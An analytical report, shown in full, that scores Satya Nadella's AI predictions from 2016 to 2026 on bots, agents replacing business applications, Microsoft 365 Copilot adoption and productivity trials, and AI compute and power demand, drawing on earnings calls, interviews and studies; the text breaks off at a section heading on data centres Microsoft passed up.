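# Satya Nadella's AI predictions, 2016 to 2025, and how they turned out

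## Bots and agents as replacements for applications, 2016 and 2024

Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft since 2014, has made many forecasts about artificial intelligence since 2016, at developer conferences, on podcasts and in calls with investors. Several concern the future of applications, the separate programs people open to do tasks such as booking a room or filing an expense claim.

Microsoft sells most of what Nadella predicts. In its results for July to September 2026 (*FY27 Q1*), the company put $76.8 billion of its $92.3 billion revenue under the heading "Agents and Infra". A forecast that agents will take over office work is therefore also a sales pitch, and sometimes it announces a product plan that Nadella has the power to carry out. A prediction that comes true in Microsoft's own products is weaker evidence of foresight than one that comes true elsewhere.

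This report scores each forecast on Nadella's exact words, their date and the outcome they imply, not on headlines or paraphrases. Each claim gets one of five verdicts as of December 2026: right, partly right, wrong, not yet due, or not scorable, which means that it names no outcome that could show it false. Nadella seldom gives a date for the outcome. An undated forecast is right once the outcome happens. It is wrong only if events have ruled the outcome out, or if the longest period that a phrase such as "in the years to come" could reasonably mean has passed. Until then it is not yet due. Separate claims in one speech get separate verdicts.

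### Build 2016 and conversation as a platform

Nadella opened Build, Microsoft's annual developer conference, in San Francisco on 30 March 2016. "Bots are the new apps," he told an audience of 5,000, according to a USA Today report carried by the television station KSDK. He described people talking to digital assistants and bots, and assistants talking to bots, and said his listeners would see this world "in the years to come". At the time, a bot meant software that did a task by holding a conversation on a messaging service, as Popular Science's *Microsoft Thinks Everyone Should Have An Army Of Bots* defines it.

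Microsoft called the scheme "Conversations as a Platform". A company post from four months later, Microsoft's *Progress in the shift to conversational computing* (2016), compares its parts to older computing. Language replaces windows and buttons as the interface, and bots replace apps. The digital assistant (Cortana, at Microsoft) works like a browser. The user talks to it, and it calls up the right bot. Devine (2016) reported in *Microsoft talks up 'conversations as a platform' at Build 2016* that Nadella thought the change could matter as much as the graphical interface, the web and touch had.

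An onstage demonstration showed the parts working together. A user chatting with a friend in Dublin on Skype, Microsoft's calling and messaging service, planned a visit and blocked out the days in her calendar without leaving the chat. Cortana brought in a Westin Hotels bot, which booked a room using details from the chat, and then suggested another friend to visit in the city, according to Digital Trends (2016). Westin still supplied the service, but the user reached it through Microsoft's assistant without opening a hotel app or website.

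The bots' weak point was language. Popular Science noted that developers had to write each exchange by hand because the bots did not generate their own replies. Microsoft offered tools for recognising meaning, but in an example from ITPro's *Build 2016* (2016), the developer of a pizza bot still had to decide whether "send a pizza to my crib" meant delivery to the customer's house. A request that nobody had foreseen was likely to fail. Customers also had to guess what a bot could do, because an empty message box does not show the options as an app's buttons do.

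The week before the speech, Microsoft had released Tay, a chatbot that talked freely with 18- to 24-year-olds on Twitter and the messaging service Kik. According to *Hi, My Name Is Clippy* (Ingram, 2016), users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages in less than 24 hours, and the company took it offline. "We are back to the drawing board," Nadella said on stage. His forecast needed software that was both flexible and dependable, but in the spring of 2016 Microsoft could offer either scripted bots that were safe but rigid or a free-talking bot that strangers could steer.

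Other companies were also betting on bots. Facebook was about to let developers put them into Messenger, and Slack had opened its office chat to them. Ingram reported that the model for all these companies was China, where over half a billion people used Tencent's WeChat for anything from finding a date to updating a bank account.

Developers showed interest at first. Within four months, more than 30,000 of them were building with the Bot Framework, the toolkit Microsoft had launched at the conference. By then Skype had bots from the travel sites Hipmunk and Skyscanner and the ticket seller StubHub, but Microsoft published no count of the people using bots built with the toolkit.

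Cortana was the first part to decline. In 2019 Nadella said that it would never be competitive with Google Assistant or Amazon's Alexa, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Kills Cortana in Windows*, and in July 2020 Microsoft announced the end of the mobile app. Microsoft's *End of support for Cortana* dates the end of the Windows app to the spring of 2023, though Android Authority (2023) put the end of Windows support in August. Cortana left Teams and the mobile Office apps that autumn, and its last features in Outlook were removed in June 2024. Microsoft closed Skype in May 2025. The Bot Framework lasted longest. According to Microsoft's *What is the Bot Framework SDK?*, the company has archived the code and stopped handling support requests on 31 December 2025. It now directs developers to a newer kit for building agents. Microsoft's migration guide adds that two of the old language services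 have also been retired, and recommends OpenAI's models in their place.

Nadella's 2016 prediction that "bots are the new apps" was wrong. It was about "the years to come", and ten years is long enough on any fair reading of that phrase. People still reach their bank or hotel through an app or a website, and Microsoft has retired the assistant, the messaging service and the toolkit that the prediction relied on.

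### Whether ChatGPT proved him right

Nadella was early but largely right about the direction of change, as ChatGPT and its successors have shown. People now give computers instructions in ordinary language, and an assistant that calls other programs on a user's behalf is a fair description of an AI agent in 2026. But the many single-purpose bots never arrived. One general assistant does the work of many narrow ones, and it reached the public as an app, which is what bots were supposed to replace. Nadella noticed this in February 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Satya Nadella*, that ChatGPT had "real escape velocity" as a consumer product and that he always saw it in the top five of the App Store.

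Nadella's timing was poor. In 2016 he said the industry was "on the cusp of a new frontier", according to *Build 2016*, Microsoft's own summary of the conference (Ho, 2016). ChatGPT came out more than six years later, in November 2022, and relied on large language models, which learn from text how to reply and need no script. Developers who believed him in 2016 learned a method they later had to abandon.

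OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, won the consumer market for conversational software that Nadella had aimed at with Cortana and the Bot Framework. Microsoft shared in that success because it had invested in OpenAI in 2019, a separate and much better decision. Nadella told Patel he had learned a similar lesson in the 1990s, when Microsoft adapted to the web but missed search. He said that a company must see both the technical trend and "where the value is going to be created". His broader 2016 claim, that conversation would become a basic way of using computers, is partly right.

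### The BG2 podcast and "SaaS is dead"

In December 2024 Nadella again discussed the future of applications, this time business software, on BG2, a podcast by the investors Bill Gurley and Brad Gerstner. Companies rent most business software over the internet, usually at a price per user, an arrangement called software as a service (SaaS). His remarks became famous as "SaaS is dead", and a year later *Is SaaS Dead?* (2025), by the market research firm IDC, still attributed those words to him.

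The slogan's words do not appear in the long passage that Windows Central's *Hey, why do I need Excel?* quotes word for word. In that passage, Nadella said of the agent era, "the notion that business applications exist, that's probably where they'll all collapse". The slogan drops the "probably" and presents his prediction as something that has already happened. It also refers to SaaS, while Nadella was talking about applications as separate products. SaaS is a way of delivering and charging for software, and a vendor can use it for agents as well.

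His argument starts from the idea that a business application consists of a database, a set of rules and a screen. In a program for staff expenses, for example, the database holds the claims, the rules might require a manager's approval for anything above $500, and the screen shows the form that employees fill in and the list that managers click through. Programmers call what such software does to its records CRUD, for create, read, update and delete. The company has other programs built the same way for personnel and accounts, and its employees carry information between them.

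An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by calling programs and data itself. If a manager asks an agent to deal with last week's expenses, it reads the claims, checks the personnel database to see who reports to whom, applies the $500 rule and enters the payments in the accounts. Since the agent works across all the databases, the rule no longer needs to be in the expenses program. Nadella said, "All the logic will be in the AI tier." Nobody needs the program's screen for routine cases either. The program is reduced to a store of records much like any other, so he expected that "people will start replacing the back ends", meaning the systems behind the screen. There would then be little left to sell as a separate application.

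Nadella said that Microsoft would push this "pretty aggressively" with Dynamics, its software for sales, finance and customer service. Fisher (2024) reports in *Microsoft CEO* that Kane Simms, founder of the consultancy VUX World, took such talk as a sign that Microsoft was ready to disrupt itself. A forecast against one's own product deserves some extra weight, but less in this case because Microsoft also sells the agents and the cloud computing they use.

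Moving the rules from applications to agents is the doubtful step. Ivan Landabaso, a partner at the investment firm JME Ventures, found the idea compelling but expected the move to be slow and complex because companies depend so heavily on their existing systems, Fisher reported. Some rules may also work better in applications. An approval limit, for example, must be applied the same way every time and leave a record for auditors. Ordinary code does this easily, while a language model may need checking.

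Nadella's own example on the podcast did not fit his thesis well. He said that Excel with an AI assistant and the programming language Python built in was "like having a data analyst", and Fisher pointed out that this describes an application that AI has improved. Nadella did add that AI might at some point generate all of Excel. Two months later, in the interview with Patel, he sounded even more cautious. He said that business customers always want several suppliers and that in enterprise software there would be "by category, different winners". A market divided that way is still a market for something like applications. He also expected new ways of working to take time, because management has to redesign the work itself.

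### Business software by late 2026

Dynamics is the obvious place to look for the collapse, since Nadella chose it himself. On a call with investors on 29 July 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that Dynamics 365 revenue had grown 13% in a year. Orders for finance and operations software grew at a healthy rate, but growth in orders for customer-relationship software continued to slow, and sales took longer to close. Paid business seats for Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel and Outlook, rose 6%, mainly among small firms and frontline workers. The slowdown in customer-relationship software might be an early sign of what Nadella described, or it might be ordinary caution among buyers. The other figures are those of a growing business. All of them come from one vendor, however. Salesforce, ServiceNow and Workday depend far more on business applications than Microsoft does,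 so a loss of demand would affect them sooner.

Agents have multiplied. In May 2026 Microsoft launched Agent 365, a service in which companies register their agents to track and control them. Microsoft (2026) reports that the service held nearly 40 million agents two months after the launch and more than 50 million by 17 November. A registered agent may see little use, however, and the total doesn't show how many applications customers have given up. Microsoft wrote in November that having so many agents raised the question of what they cost and whether they were worth it.

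The way Microsoft rebuilt Dynamics is better evidence. By July 2026 the company was opening more than 650,000 actions in the software to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that AI systems use to call other programs. An agent can therefore work in sales, finance or personnel records without using the screen interface, much as Nadella foresaw. But he told investors that it does so under the same rules, permissions and audit trails "as any application user". The agent has replaced the person at the screen, but the rules remain in the application's middle layer, as they were in 2024.

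Nadella was partly right about the mechanism. Agents do work across databases, and the screen matters less, but the business logic has stayed in the product that Microsoft intended to change first. It is too early to judge his prediction that business applications will collapse. He set no date for it, only two years have passed, and companies often keep such systems for decades.

Pricing has changed faster than the software. Charging per user works well for programs that people operate by hand but poorly for agents, because an agent can run all night and add to the vendor's costs without adding a user. Nadella explained this in June 2026 to the technology analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*. He said efficiency gains let Microsoft hold the price of its office software for more than a decade while people were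 operating it. But with a thousand agents querying a database around the clock, he said, "there is real marginal cost to software".

Thompson asked whether the future was a mixture of per-user and usage charges, and Nadella replied, "100%." Companies would still buy seats, but as a prepaid allowance of usage, because they need to budget. Nadella was less enthusiastic about charging by results, which he likened to a royalty, because customers who do well out of the software do not want to share the proceeds. Thompson also suggested that E7, a new bundle at about double the price, was a way to earn more per user while the number of users fell. Nadella answered only that seats package usage for customers who need to budget. The bundle includes the AI assistant, security products and Agent 365, and customers bought millions of seats in its first two months.

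By then Microsoft was already changing its pricing. It introduced usage billing in June for GitHub Copilot, its assistant for programmers, and in July for Cowork, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that carries out longer tasks. Dynamics is moving to the same mixture, and its customer-service customers used four times as many credits in one quarter as in the quarter before. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that the number of Copilot customers using such credits grew by more than 75% between July and September. Usage billing has been on by default for small-business Copilot licences since 1 December, with a preset limit of 4,000 credits per user per month that resellers can cut to zero. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, expects office customers to adopt usage billing more slowly than programmers did.

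IDC had forecast in 2025 that pricing by seat alone would be obsolete by 2028, with 70% of software vendors rebuilding their prices around consumption, outcomes or similar measures. Nadella's "100%" is much the same prediction. It is too early to judge it for the industry, and for Microsoft it describes a policy that he sets himself.

In the interview with Thompson, Nadella also softened his language of 2024. Asked whether software was dead, he answered, "I think software is alive." He traced the talk of its death to SaaS firms having tied data, logic and interface together and built a business model on the bundle. They would now have to rebuild the pieces for agents, and he expected the market to grow as a result, just as the cloud had brought Microsoft subscribers who had never bought its servers. Latent Space (2026), introducing another interview with him after the same conference, linked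 a revived debate about the "End of SaaS" to AI changing the choice between building software and buying it. If companies drop their SaaS subscriptions because they can write their own programs cheaply, that will be little evidence for Nadella's argument about rules moving to agents.

He also told Thompson that "the new apps are agents", which is nearly his 2016 sentence with "agents" in place of "bots". In 2016 he used it to describe a world that people would soon see, but in 2026 it was a label for Microsoft's security, coding and office products. Neither it nor "software is alive" can be scored as a prediction. Microsoft had been first to market with an AI assistant for programmers, but Nadella said frankly that Anthropic changed the business when it "showed up with a model" and the agent loop, in which the AI keeps working through a task step by step.

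## Copilot adoption and productivity at work

Nadella's claims about office work depend on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a paid assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. He introduced it in a livestream on 16 March 2023. He said AI had until then worked "behind the scenes" in search engines and autocorrect, and now people would direct it themselves. He believed "this next generation of AI will unlock a new wave of productivity growth", according to Redmond Channel Partner's *AI Powered Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Off Impressive Capabilities* (2023).

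For an office assistant to raise productivity widely, firms have to buy it, and their staff have to use it and produce more or better work in the same time. Nadella gave no number or date for either adoption or productivity gains. Macquarie Research analysts estimated that Copilot could bring in as much as $14 billion in its first year if 10% of Microsoft 365 customers used it (Fortune, 2023).

### Seats and use

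Copilot went on general sale to large companies on 1 November 2023, but Microsoft did not disclose the number of paid seats for more than two years. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported 150 million monthly users across all its Copilot products. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that follows the company, noted that Microsoft had still not disclosed sales of the office version. In January 2026, Microsoft (2026) gave its first count, 15 million paid seats. That figure excluded consumer subscriptions and office workers who use only Copilot Chat, as Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*. Microsoft (2026) gave further counts in April and July, but its *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) contains none.

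| Call with investors | Paid Copilot seats | Figures on use |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2026 | 15 million | Daily users up tenfold in a year |
| 29 April 2026 | Over 20 million | Queries per user up nearly 20% in a quarter |
| 29 July 2026 | Over 30 million | Conversations per user nearly doubled in a year |
| 28 October 2026 | No new figure | Daily users up nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year |

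Thirty million Copilot seats is about 6% of the 470 million paid Microsoft 365 seats that Redmond (2026) reported in *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*. *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) put the share at 3.3% in January. The share almost doubled in six months, but nearly three years after the launch it was still below the 10% that Macquarie had imagined for the first year.

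Some of the largest buyers are consultancies and technology contractors. Accenture has more than 740,000 Copilot seats, EY has given the E7 bundle to 400,000 employees, and Infosys, Wipro and Tata Consultancy Services have each bought at least 60,000 seats. These firms also earn fees for installing Microsoft's software at other companies, so they have a reason to buy early that hospitals and carmakers lack. But NHS England, which runs the health service in England, is now giving Copilot to 505,000 staff, and Volkswagen has announced plans for more than 330,000.

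A Copilot seat is a licence that an employer buys, and the employee may never use it. A firm that buys E7 for its security tools also gets Copilot seats, even if it doesn't want them. Microsoft describes a customer as having "high usage" when more than 80% of its users are active in a month, but a person can usually count as active by using a program once in that time.

The daily figures from October are therefore better evidence than seat counts, but Microsoft gave no starting number. Millward noted that the company offered growth rates on that call instead of new user numbers. Microsoft had also just merged its consumer and business versions of Copilot into one product, so some of the new daily users may pay nothing.

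People who use Copilot seem to use it mainly for their jobs. According to *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of usage logs, 82% to 89% of Copilot chat use is for work, compared with 27% for ChatGPT. The logs cover only the chat window, not Copilot use inside documents or inboxes.

Nadella was partly right about adoption. Firms have bought Copilot at a faster rate in each quarter for which Microsoft has published a count, and use is rising, but about 94% of the office workers who could have it do not.

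### Time saved and work produced

The best evidence on productivity comes from a randomised trial that Microsoft ran with 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers for about six months, half of whom were randomly given Copilot. Three of the four economists who wrote it worked for Microsoft and the fourth for Harvard. Their figures come from the records that Outlook, Teams and Word keep of what users do, not from workers' own estimates of the time they saved.

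Workers with a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, out of almost 12. That average includes people who rarely used Copilot. The typical worker used it in about 40% of the weeks, one in ten never used it, and average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. To estimate the effect on regular users (those who used Copilot in at least half the weeks), the economists in effect divided the 1.3 hours by the share of workers who became regular users because of the licence, a little over a third. This gave 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of email time. The calculation assumes that occasional users saved no time, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower.

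Time in meetings did not change, although people used Copilot most in Teams. Regular users completed documents with several contributors about 25% sooner, but workers did not finish more documents overall. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper on the same experiment, reports that workers spent half an hour less each week reading email and completed documents 12% faster. Meeting time fell significantly at some firms and rose significantly at as many others.

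Neither paper measures output. Outlook records how long someone spent on email, but not whether the replies were any good or won the firm any business. The regular users answered about as many email threads as before, in less time. How they used the time saved is mostly unknown, though nearly a quarter of it came from email outside working hours. A free evening is a real benefit, and it raises output per hour if the same work still gets done, but it doesn't increase the firm's total output.

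Most of the larger estimates of time saved are self-reported. In the UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 20,000 officials received licences in late 2024 and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The UK government's *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings* reports a saving of 43 minutes a day from a later National Health Service trial with more than 30,000 staff in 90 organisations. Participants in the NHS trial estimated their own savings, according to Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025).

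The government also projected that a full roll-out could save up to 400,000 hours a month, which is hard to reconcile with a saving of 43 minutes a day per person. Over 20 working days, that saving comes to about 14 hours a month, or 430,000 hours for the 30,000 people in the trial alone, which is more than the projection for everyone. The projection seems to come from multiplying the time saved on each task by the number of tasks. For instance, its 83,333 hours saved on taking notes are exactly five minutes for each of a million online meetings.

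The NHS trial's average saving of 43 minutes a day happens to match the 3.6 hours a week that Dillon and colleagues estimated for regular users in email-heavy office jobs. Across everyone with a licence, their measured saving on email was about 15 minutes a day. An average of 43 minutes is generous for half a million people, many of whom spend their day with patients, though some clinicians may well save that much. NHS England nonetheless cited the trial when it announced the roll-out to 505,000 staff, and in July 2026 Nadella told investors that the trial "showed" the saving, without adding that it was self-reported.

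The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) examined whether time saved with Copilot led to more output. The department gave out 1,000 licences for three months, about 70% of them to volunteers and the rest at random. It asked the licence holders to keep a diary for a week, and 32% did. For each task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. The analysts counted the time as a loss if the person had thrown the result away or had done the task only because Copilot was available.

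Even by that strict method, most kinds of task took slightly less time with Copilot, though scheduling and making images took longer. Slides took seven minutes less on average but were worse and needed correcting, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. The analysts found no evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement. This leaves the question open, because the analysts interviewed only six such colleagues and a diary of minutes saved could not have shown a rise in the department's output.

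Other studies are about how people feel. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compares survey answers from 1,716 users with those from staff who had no licence. Users rated their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale and the quality of their own work 0.49 points higher, according to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*. The department did not assign the licences at random or survey staff beforehand, so the users may have been happier from the start. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that researchers and administrators both rated Copilot useful in two rounds of questions, but that ratings clearly rose between rounds only among the researchers.

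The time people save with AI may come in pieces too short to use, or be spent checking what the AI wrote. Finishing a report on Tuesday instead of Thursday doesn't get it approved any sooner if the committee meets on Friday. In a hospital, half an hour less paperwork allows more treatment only if somebody books another patient into that time.

### The argument that work must be reorganised first

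Nadella offered an explanation for slow results in his February 2025 interview with Patel. Before personal computers, he said, a multinational made forecasts by sending faxes and office memos, and the numbers arrived perhaps just in time for the next quarter. Then someone emailed everyone a spreadsheet to fill in. The gain came from changing how forecasts were made rather than speeding up the old process. He expected office work to need a similar change before AI raised productivity.

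Economists made this argument long before Microsoft did. Dillon and colleagues cite research on earlier waves of computing, when the larger gains often required firms to redesign their processes and shift responsibilities.

The economists' results fit this fairly well. People changed what they could change alone, such as how they handled their inbox, but shortening a meeting requires everyone's agreement. People's employers also explained about 26% of the variation in how often they used Copilot, while their earlier habits in Outlook, Teams and Word explained 12%. Training and management may account for that difference, but the economists had no data on either.

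If shared habits are the obstacle, workers whose close colleagues also have Copilot should change more. This more direct check found no significant difference, but it was weak because each firm could buy only 300 licences at the time. Even in the better-supplied half of the sample, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had one.

Nadella's argument can excuse any outcome, because he can credit AI if output rises and otherwise say the firm has not reorganised enough. He gave no date by which the reorganisation should be complete and no way to recognise when it is, so his explanation, as stated, cannot be scored.

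Company-wide deployments should make this argument easier to test. Microsoft reported that the number of large customers giving Copilot to most of their office staff grew by nearly 75% in the quarter to June 2026. Workers at these companies no longer have to use it alone, as most people in the trial did. If such companies redesign their work and still produce no more per employee after several years, the argument will have failed. So far, on its calls with investors, Microsoft has mainly reported these customers' seats, usage and satisfaction.

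Copilot has also changed. The randomised trial and the civil service pilots tested the versions available from 2023 to early 2025, which mostly summarised and drafted text. Cowork, which handles longer tasks, became generally available only in June 2026, and it may affect output more because it can finish a whole job. It is too early to judge Nadella's forecast of a new wave of productivity growth, but the trials support the smaller claim that Copilot saves regular users some time.

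### GitHub Copilot and the coding agents

Programmers have reorganised their work around AI faster than office staff have, but Microsoft led the change only briefly. It owns GitHub, where people store and share much of the world's software, and released GitHub Copilot before ChatGPT existed. The early version of Copilot suggested the next few lines of code while a programmer typed. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code reads the existing code, makes a change, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The programmer then reviews the result.

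Microsoft had the customers and the site itself, but Anthropic changed the business with that step, as Nadella conceded to Thompson in June 2026. His 2023 picture of a person directing an assistant fit the first kind of tool much better than the second.

GitHub Copilot has kept growing. Microsoft reported 50 million users in July 2026 but did not say how many paid or how often they used it. Six months earlier, it had reported 4.7 million paid subscribers. Revenue rose sharply after the switch to usage-based billing. Microsoft also sells access to its rivals' models through Copilot, where users can choose models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its stake in Anthropic brought a gain of $3.2 billion in that quarter.

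Nadella told investors on the same call that one in three pull requests on GitHub involved an agent. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which the people in charge of the code can accept or reject. By October agents were opening more than a third of all pull requests, and the number they opened had grown sixfold in six months. These figures cover agents from every company, so they are evidence of how programming has changed, not of how well Copilot competes. They also include proposals that may be rejected.

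## Demand for computing and power, and the Jevons argument

Nadella made four main claims about AI's demand for computing and power between October 2024 and November 2025. On 30 October 2024 he told investors that a lack of data centres and power was holding Microsoft back, and a year later he said on the BG2 podcast that the constraint was power, not chips. On 27 January 2025 he posted that cheaper AI would make its use soar. The next month he told Patel that agents would "exponentially increase compute usage", meaning the use of computing capacity. In the same interview he predicted that the industry would build too much, that prices would fall, and that Microsoft would gladly lease capacity in 2027 and 2028.

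Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, rents out compute, so talk of endless demand helps its sales. The forecast of falling prices is less obviously self-serving, though Microsoft also rents a good deal of capacity from others and could benefit from lower prices.

### The DeepSeek post

The week before the post, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that competed with OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and OpenAI charged $60, according to The Verge's *Inside Microsoft’s quick embrace of DeepSeek*. If good AI needed so little computing, the companies building data centres might have overspent. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

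Nadella posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" a few hours before the US stock market opened. He predicted that use of AI would "skyrocket" as the technology became more efficient and easier to get, and that it would become "a commodity we just can't get enough of". Michigan Public's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025) took this as a message to investors not to worry. The message was certainly convenient, but Nadella had been thinking about the problem before the market fell. The Verge noted that he had warned on BG2 in December of a breakthrough that would let AI firms do more with less computing, and Microsoft had R1 running on Azure within about ten days.

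The paradox comes from the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's consumption of coal. Each engine burned less coal for the same work, but people found so many new uses for the cheaper steam power that total coal consumption rose.

Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity *e* is constant, a price cut multiplies use by (new price ÷ old price)^(−*e*) and spending by (new price ÷ old price)^(1−*e*). Suppose a company buys 100 million tokens at $10 per million, spending $1,000, and the price then falls 90% to $1 per million.

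| Elasticity | Tokens used after the cut | New bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 316 million (about 3.2 times as many) | $316 (down 68%) |
| 1 | 1 billion (10 times as many) | $1,000 (unchanged) |
| 1.5 | 3.2 billion (about 32 times as many) | $3,162 (about triple) |

If the price fell because each token now takes a tenth of the computing, the last column also shows demand for chips and power. At an elasticity of 0.5, the company uses three times as many tokens on a third of the hardware, leaving the rest idle. The Jevons paradox requires an elasticity above 1. Nadella's claim is weaker than the paradox, because use can rise a great deal whether elasticity is above or below 1.

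Use may also have risen because models improved, a possibility Patel raised in February 2025. He said that tokens already cost him almost nothing, about two cents per million, and that he would happily pay 100 times more for a smarter model. Nadella replied that intelligence had to get both "better and cheaper". In India, he said, Microsoft had sold few copies of its database software for customers' own servers but did far more business once they could rent computing and pay for what they used. That is a fair example of a lower price opening up a market, because customers were buying much the same thing as before. AI models have changed much more. A firm that began using coding agents in 2026 may have done so because the agents could finally finish the job, and it might have been willing to pay the 2025 price.

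Testing the Jevons paradox would require data on a model's token use before and after a price cut, with the model otherwise unchanged, and a comparison with models whose prices had stayed the same. A test over several years would require the price of a fixed level of ability and the total computing used to supply it. Microsoft's published figures provide parts of this evidence. In July 2026, Microsoft reported that a new voice model had cut the cost of GPUs, the chips that run most AI, by 89% in Dynamics. Use of the feature would have to rise about ninefold before it needed more GPUs than it did at the start. Microsoft also reported that the number of customers using Foundry, its service for building AI, at a rate of a trillion tokens a year had quadrupled. This figure counts only heavy users, and the effect of cheaper tokens can't be separated from that of better models.

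### Azure's growth and the customers behind it

Demand for computing has grown sharply. Azure's revenue rose 41% in fiscal 2026 and passed $100 billion. In July to September 2026 it rose 48% to $33.2 billion, the first quarterly revenue figure Microsoft has published for Azure (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*). Microsoft added a gigawatt of capacity between April and June, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and said it was on track to double its total capacity in two years.

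Microsoft was also getting more from each machine, and by July it had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot workloads since the start of the year. Jevons described this pattern, in which efficiency and total use rise together. But Hood told investors that the capacity these gains freed was "quickly monetized" because demand exceeded supply, so much of it probably went to customers who were already waiting at current prices. This is evidence of strong demand, but it doesn't show how demand would respond to a price cut.

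OpenAI and other model companies account for a sizeable part of the demand. Microsoft said that nearly 90% of its $214 billion cloud revenue in fiscal 2026 came from other customers, so the model companies provided more than $21 billion. The cloud total includes office software as well as Azure. If the model companies spent nearly all of that money on Azure, they provided about a fifth of Azure's revenue.

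OpenAI and Anthropic account for a larger share of Microsoft's future business than of its current business. At the end of June 2026, Microsoft had $678 billion in contracted future revenue, up 84% from a year earlier, or 25% excluding OpenAI. These growth rates imply that OpenAI accounts for at least $210 billion of the total, nearly a third. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's compute between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026).

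Such contracts are valuable only if the customer can pay. Foley (2025), in *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings*, cited The Register's calculation that OpenAI could have lost $11.5 billion in one quarter of 2025. But all the growth in Microsoft's backlog between April and June 2026 came from customers other than the model companies.

Customers have also begun to economise. "Once you have consumption, everyone will optimize," Nadella told Thompson in June 2026, meaning that people who pay by use look for ways to save. He described an agent for the dairy cooperative Land O'Lakes that got the same result from a model a hundredth the size. In an essay reported on 6 December in *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026), he wrote that the question was "how much intelligence the task is worth". One of his examples was a small program that determines in milliseconds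 whether a job needs a large model.

This falls short of "a commodity we just can't get enough of", but it doesn't refute the Jevons argument, because using a smaller model for the same result is a gain in efficiency. If demand is elastic, firms will spend the savings on more tasks and Azure will keep growing; otherwise, their bills will shrink. Microsoft introduced usage billing for its Copilot products only a few months ago, so it is too soon to tell which will happen.

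Nadella's January 2025 post was partly right. AI use soared, and Microsoft cannot meet the demand, but the company's figures don't yet show whether falling prices were the main reason.

His claim about agents was right if "exponentially" just means very fast. He reasoned that a person can start only so many programs, while an agent can start programs that start others. In June 2026 he told Thompson that compute for running models had "exploded" in GitHub and Microsoft 365, and that he wished Microsoft had better anticipated how many agents would use GitHub. The sixfold rise in agents' pull requests over six months is stronger evidence, because it includes agents from Microsoft's rivals. Microsoft does not publish how much of Azure's computing goes to agents, so whether the growth was exponential in the mathematical sense remains untested.

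### Power, chips and a lasting shortage

A company can order and install chips within months, but a data centre and its power supply take far longer. When demand jumped after ChatGPT, Microsoft ran short of space for them. "There is DCs [data centres]. There is power," Nadella told investors on an October 2024 call. He called this a "short-term constraint" and felt "pretty good" that some of supply and demand would match up in the second half of the fiscal year, January to June 2025.

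That forecast was wrong. In January 2025 Hood said Microsoft had been "short power and space", according to CFO Dive. In July she expected the shortage to ease during the new fiscal year, and in October she moved the date again.

| Call with investors | Capital expenditure in the quarter | Outlook for supply |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2024 | $20 billion | Some relief from January to June 2025 |
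| 29 October 2025 | $34.9 billion | Shortage to last until at least June 2026 |
| 29 July 2026 | $41 billion | Demand still above capacity |
| 28 October 2026 | $45.2 billion | Demand still above supply, some outside capacity late |

The spending figures show only roughly how much Microsoft built. Component prices rose in 2026, so each dollar bought less. In July 2026 the company also changed how it accounts for buildings, and many data-centre leases that would once have counted as capital expenditure no longer do. This change made the $45.2 billion figure lower than it would have been under the old rule. Spending also fell short of the more than $50 billion that Microsoft had forecast, partly because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

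On BG2, around the start of November 2025, Nadella said the biggest issue was "not a compute glut, but it's power", according to Tom's Hardware. Without more power, he said, he might have chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". Redmondmag's *Microsoft Is Sitting on a Pile of Unused GPUs* (2025) summed this up as Microsoft being unable to get power for its chips, but Nadella also mentioned the difficulty of finishing buildings "fast enough close to power", so the shortage was of completed data centres with electricity connected.

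Nadella was describing his own company rather than making a forecast, and outsiders cannot inspect Microsoft's warehouses to check this. But his description matches what Hood had told investors ten months earlier, so it was probably right for Microsoft at the time. It fits 2026 less fully, because by then the price of the machines had also become a problem.

### The data centres Microsoft passed up

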